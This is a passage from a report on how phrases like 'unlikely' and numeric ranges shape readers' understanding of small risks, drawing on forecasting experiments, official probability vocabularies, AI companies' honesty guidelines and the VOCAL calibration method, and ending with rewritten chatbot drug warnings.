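0.80p − 0.46(1 − p).

This is positive only if p is above about 37%. For an event that happens one time in five, an adviser would gain more credibility on average by saying "unlikely", despite losing more when the event happens.

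The calculation is only a rough guide when the event is a harm. Each person in the experiment judged a single forecast, about a stock rising, and people may not average their impressions of a speaker the way the calculation does. Collins and Mandel note that losses tend to weigh more than gains and that decisions about saving lives might produce stronger effects. A patient who has a stroke after reading that one was unlikely may never trust the source again, however many of its other forecasts were right.

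Collins and Mandel also found that people judged the adviser largely by whether the advice they read into the forecast had worked out. Credibility had a correlation of 0.60 with a combined measure of how clear the advice seemed and whether the outcome supported it. Adding the forecast's numerical error to this measure barely improved the prediction of credibility. This is less surprising given that the error for forecasts of 25% and 75% could only be 0.25 or 0.75, depending on whether the forecast favored the outcome that occurred. Still, the findings suggest that someone who reads "unlikely to cause harm" as "go ahead and take it" may blame the speaker for bad advice the speaker never explicitly gave.

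### Does "a small chance" protect the speaker?

If direction causes the loss of credibility, a positive phrase should reduce credibility less than a negative one when the harm happens. *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2018), a conference poster, reports a test of this with 436 people. Some read that it was "doubtful" that floodwater would reach 7 km, and others read that there was "a small chance" that it would. In pilot studies, people had taken these phrases to mean 25% and 30.5%, respectively. The water then reached 7 km.

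People rated "doubtful" as less correct than "a small chance", as expected, but the expert who said "doubtful" didn't lose significantly more credibility. Whether a phrase pointed toward the event or away from it affected credibility only for high probabilities, when the phrases were "not entirely definite" and "a good chance" and the flood didn't happen. Jenkins and Harris suggest that "a small chance" is too ambiguous to have much effect, because it can point either way.

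This casts some doubt on the trust result from the landslide study. The same 55 people saw every phrase in that study, so they could compare the positive and negative versions directly, which may have made the wording seem more important. Most readers of a warning see only one version. However, the poster compared only one pair of low-probability phrases, and "doubtful" may not have the same effect as "unlikely".

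### Warnings from an AI system

The experts in all these experiments were human. The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues did use answers from an AI system, but participants answered factual questions instead of deciding whether to take a medicine. It therefore measured how much people relied on the system, not how cautious they were about a harm.

A chatbot can also give the same warning to more people than a doctor can. Suppose it tells 10,000 people that a drug is unlikely to harm them, and the risk is 2%. About 200 will be harmed, and if they react like the people who read about the lava, they will lose more trust in the chatbot than if it had given them the 2% figure. The other 9,800 will have no reason to think the warning was wrong, even if they took "unlikely" to mean 20%.

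## How should a warning state a small risk?

A warning about a small risk should usually include a number, because readers agree much more closely on the size of the risk when they see one. The words around the number also affect whether readers think about the harm happening or not happening.

### A number next to the word

Wintle and colleagues compared four ways of telling people how Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the standard for US intelligence reports, defines phrases such as "unlikely". Each of the 924 participants read eight sentences in one of the four formats, then gave the lowest and highest probabilities the writer could have meant, and a best estimate.

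The researchers scored how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose someone answers 1–15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%. The ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the score is 53%.

| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |
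| In a box that opened under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| In a separate table | 39% | 64% |
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |

The box and the table had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the people given them used them. Those who opened the table did so for only about two of the eight sentences. A company that defined its chatbot's probability words on a help page would probably have the same problem.

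The result for brackets is a little less impressive than it looks, because anyone could score 100% by copying the two numbers. It shows that most readers will accept a stated number over their own reading of the word, but not that they make better decisions. Across the four formats, "unlikely" still had the lowest overlap of the phrases tested.

### Is the word needed at all?

If readers have the number, the word may add nothing. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the US. Each person read one forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger. An analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half would survive, or that half would die. Some people saw only the word, some saw the word with NATO's range for it (10–40% for "unlikely"), and others saw only the range.

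| Forecast | Average overlap with NATO's range | Best estimates inside the range | Best estimates of about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 72% | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 75% | 69% | 6% |

Adding the word to the range made no significant difference. With the word alone, the median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though everyone had just seen NATO's scale (some without its numbers).

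Some of those answers may come from the forecast's wording, since a reader who sees that "half of these civilians" will die could enter 50%. But agreement was still lower with words alone when the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50%. Of the people who saw only words, 11% gave about 50% as their lowest, highest and best estimate, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. The researchers suspect that these people don't translate probability words into numbers at all. If so, "unlikely to cause harm" gives them little idea of the size of the risk.

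Adding a word can make a number less effective at conveying a risk. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 study by Knapp and others in which people read about the side effects of a cancer medicine. Some saw "common (up to 1 in 10)" and others saw only "up to 1 in 10". Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw "common" overestimated it far more, and their answers varied more. Teigen similarly reports that people thought complications affecting 2 patients in 1,000 were worse when the description called the risk high than when it called it low.

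### The cost of a number

A number can make a writer seem to know more than they do. Between 2004 and 2011, Barnes, who worked in a Canadian intelligence unit, promoted phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, his analysts resisted at first because numbers, especially percentages, might look scientifically calculated, but they got used to the practice. The worry applies more strongly to a chatbot, which can produce a percentage for an untested drug as easily as for a well-studied one.

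Teigen's review describes a principle from Budescu and Wallsten that a forecast should be only as precise as the evidence behind it. A chatbot with good trial data could write "about 5%", and one with weaker data could write "between 2% and 10%". A chatbot that gives a range should state both ends. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which people's answers were pulled less toward the middle of the scale when they saw "0–33%" than when they saw "< 33%".

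The range should also describe the risk itself. In the experiments above, the range after "unlikely" defined the word, and Mandel and Irwin warn that readers may mistake such a definition for the analyst's uncertainty about the event. If a chatbot estimated a risk at 5% but wrote "unlikely (0–33%)", using the IPCC's definition, readers would get a vague range instead of a fairly precise estimate.

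Another common objection, that many people are bad with numbers, is true but doesn't favour official word scales. In both experiments, people with weaker number skills also agreed less with the official meanings.

### What officials call a 5% risk

Writers who want to use only words could take them from an official vocabulary, but these vocabularies differ on what to call a 5% risk. The table uses scales set out by Ho and colleagues and by Teigen, and the medicine wording from Knapp's study. Where 5% is the boundary between two categories, the table lists both.

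| Vocabulary | Term for 5% |
|---|---|
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | Remote / very unlikely |
| British Defence Intelligence | Remote or highly unlikely |
| NATO | Highly unlikely |
| European Food Safety Authority | Extremely unlikely / very unlikely |
| IPCC | Very unlikely (also "unlikely") |
| European medicine leaflets | Common |
| Calman's 1996 scale for medical risks | High risk |

The medicine leaflets and the intelligence scales can both be right, because a side effect that one patient in twenty gets is common compared with other side effects, yet any one patient is very unlikely to get it. But a chatbot that has learned from both kinds of text could call the side effect either "common" or "very unlikely", and a patient would react quite differently to the two descriptions.

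Ho and colleagues note that the wording of a European guideline on side effects didn't match how people understood it. Calman's scale, which calls any risk above 1% "high", has the same problem. Teigen reports that students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean about 40–50% and "low risk" to mean about 5–10%.

A better approach is to base the dictionary on how people already use the words. Ho and colleagues did this with answers from Americans, then tested the result on people in Britain and Australia. With their better method, "very unlikely" covered 0–15% and "unlikely" covered 15–40%. About 50% of the British best estimates and 45% of the Australian ones fell inside the new ranges, compared with 27% and 25% inside the IPCC's.

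Part of the improvement comes from making the extreme categories wider, so that more answers fall inside them. Still, an AI company could use such a dictionary to choose its models' words without expecting any reader to look it up. Its models would then describe a 5% risk as "very unlikely". This is a poor substitute for a number, because about half of readers' estimates would still fall outside the intended range.

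### Pointing toward the harm

"There is a small chance of harm" draws more attention to the harm than "unlikely" does, but it isn't much better at conveying a 5% risk. In the climate experiments, people took "a small possibility" to mean 15–19%. Such phrases can also draw attention to either the harm or its absence. Teigen suspects that moving "small" to the end, as in "the chance of harm is small", makes readers think more about the harm not happening.

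The extra attention is useful only if it leads people to take precautions that are worth taking. Positive phrases led to fewer missed evacuations in the landslide game but nearly twice as many needless ones. Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a harm that would cost H. If the risk of harm is 5%, the precaution is worthwhile when

0.05 × H > C,

so the harm has to be more than 20 times as bad as the precaution. Going without a useful medicine to avoid a mild headache fails this test. Calling a doctor to avoid liver damage easily passes it.

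A percentage can draw attention to the harm without a vague word like "small". When people explained a "30% chance" of success, they gave reasons why it would happen about as often as reasons why it wouldn't. Teigen writes that for bad outcomes, most of the reasons were for why the event would happen, at even lower percentages. He doesn't say how low the percentage can go before this stops, so it may not hold at 5%.

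The wording around a number can also affect whether readers think about why an event would happen or why it wouldn't. People who read that a glacier had an "over 30% chance" of shrinking to half its size mostly explained why it would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly explained why the melting would slow down. "Under 10%" is therefore probably more reassuring than "about 5%", although it allows for a higher risk.

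### "Likely to be harmless"

"Likely to be harmless" is a bad way to describe a 5% risk because it suggests a risk of about 30%, even higher than "unlikely to cause harm" suggests. To convey a 5% risk, a writer would need something like "almost certainly harmless", which could make a serious risk too easy to ignore.

In a review, Teigen suggests giving both sides, as in "it is likely, but far from certain". A warning could read "this is very unlikely to harm you, but it could". Teigen bases this advice on research about how each kind of phrase directs attention, not on an experiment with two-sided warnings. Readers might remember only the half that fits what they already believe.

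Numbers make it easier to give both sides consistently. If 5 people in 100 get a headache, the other 95 don't.

### The case for keeping "unlikely"

Almost everyone knows the word "unlikely", and it works for both good and bad outcomes, which some other negative phrases don't. Teigen points out that "it is quite doubtful that you will miss the train" sounds as if you were hoping to miss it. A chatbot that attached a percentage to every minor remark would be tiresome to read, and Mandel and Irwin, who favour numbers, accept that words are reasonable when ease matters more than transparency.

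"Unlikely" draws attention to the harm not happening. This can also be an advantage, because it supports carrying on when that is the sensible response to the risk.

Among the scales above, only the IPCC's lets a writer use plain "unlikely" for a 5% risk. The others start "unlikely" at 10%, 15% or 20%, which weakens the argument that official scales already define the word. It can also mislead readers in opposite directions. Teigen gives the example of an intelligence report that calls a terrorist attack "unlikely". Most readers will feel reassured, but those who know the scale will notice that the report didn't say "highly unlikely", and may worry.

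There is a good case for keeping "unlikely" in casual remarks and for risks of around 20%. For a 5% risk, "very unlikely" or "highly unlikely" is better.

### What AI companies ask of their models

Models should be honest about uncertainty, according to the companies' published guidelines, but that leaves open how to word a small risk. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines in the February 2025 version. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

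OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also dropped much of the detailed style guidance, so a rule about individual probability words would now be rather out of place. The commentator Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

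Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*. The company describes it as the final authority on its vision for Claude and says that its content directly shapes the model's behaviour. An independent summary with the same title lists "truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive" among the honesty standards.

A model with a 5% estimate could meet these standards by writing "very unlikely", "a very small chance" or "5%". A model can be calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts, and still mislead its readers. Suppose it writes "unlikely" whenever it estimates a risk at 5%, and the harm happens 5% of the time. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but its readers still think the risk is about 20%.

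A rule on how to state small risks would have to consider what readers understand. OpenAI's value of human agency comes closer to this, since Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That gives a model a reason to state the probability as a number when someone has to decide whether to take a medicine.

### A dictionary for software

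Another approach is to work out what a model's phrases mean from how often its answers are right when it uses them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* does this with a method called VOCAL, which produced the 36% figure for GPT-4o's "very likely".

VOCAL gives each phrase a number between 0 and 1. An answer's confidence, c, is the average of the numbers for the phrases it contains. The program then adjusts the numbers to make the following penalty as small as possible on average:

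- −log(c) if the answer is right
- −log(1 − c) if the answer is wrong

A wrong answer given with high confidence therefore gets a large penalty. If each answer contained just one phrase, the best number for a phrase would be the share of answers containing it that were right. For example, if a model wrote "probably" in 100 answers and 80 of them were right, the best number for "probably" would be 0.8.

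Some phrases are too rare for this to work well, so VOCAL adds a second penalty when similar phrases have different numbers. It measures similarity by the short sequences the phrases share. If these are sequences of three letters, which makes the most sense for such short phrases, "likely" is more similar to its opposite, "unlikely", than to "very likely". "Likely" has four such sequences and "unlikely" has six, including the same four, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The similarity of "likely" and "very likely" is only 0.44. The penalty would therefore pull the number for "likely" more strongly toward the number for "unlikely" than toward the number for "very likely". The penalty is small, so this should matter mainly for phrases with little data.

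The method, VOCAL, improved on a dictionary based on human readings. When GPT-4o answered school maths problems, the dictionary's numbers were worse than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.41. VOCAL raised this to about 0.6. In five of six comparisons, it also beat two other methods that need only a single answer. Numbers learned from one model worked fairly well on others, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on science questions.

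A program could use this to select which answers a person should check, but it doesn't change the answer a patient reads. Even if the software treats a model's "probably" as 95%, the patient still sees "probably" and interprets it as people usually do.

VOCAL's numbers also measure how often an answer is right, not how probable an event is. Suppose a model often writes that a drug is "unlikely to cause harm", and that answer is correct 90% of the time. VOCAL could give "unlikely" a value of 0.9, even though the sentence describes a small risk. To help patients, a developer would need to check how often the harms that a model calls "unlikely" happen, then have the model state that figure or use a phrase that people understand to mean it.

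### Two rewritten warnings

Suppose good trial data show that the risk of a harm is about 5%. "This is unlikely to cause harm" is a poor warning whether the harm is mild or grave, but the best replacement depends on how severe the harm is.

| Harm | Warning with a number | If only words are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Mild headache | There is about a 5% chance that this will give you a mild headache, so you're very unlikely to get one. | This is highly unlikely to give you a headache. |
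| Permanent liver damage | There is about a 5% chance that this will permanently damage your liver. Talk to a doctor before you take it. | There is a low risk that this will permanently damage your liver. Talk to a doctor before you take it. |

Both warnings name the specific harm, because a reader who sees only the word "harm" has to guess how serious it is, and people tend to give higher probability estimates for more serious events. Both put the number first, as Jenkins and colleagues recommend.

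The headache warning ends with "very unlikely" to turn readers' attention back to the chance that they won't get a headache. Mandel and Irwin's experiment suggests that this won't help readers understand the size of the risk, and Knapp's suggests that an extra word can sometimes distort their understanding. The warning includes the phrase anyway because few people should give up a useful medicine over a 5% chance of a mild headache.

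The liver warning leaves out the words "unlikely" and "small". Liver damage is far more than 20 times as bad as the trouble of talking to a doctor, so it's worth alarming the 95 readers in 100 who would have been fine. The warning also states its advice explicitly, because people infer a recommendation from "unlikely", and here they would probably infer the wrong one. The doctor may still recommend the drug if the disease is worse than the risk.

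The versions without numbers use phrases that people read as fairly close to 5%. Quiz takers put "highly unlikely" at about 9%, and "low risk" means about 5–10% to most people, though these figures come from different studies. "Low risk" suits the liver warning better because the reader still learns that there is a risk.

If the evidence is weak, the warning should give a range and the reason for it, such as "between 2% and 10%, based on two small trials". A warning like "I'm not sure, but it's unlikely" leaves readers to guess how large the risk is and why the chatbot is unsure.
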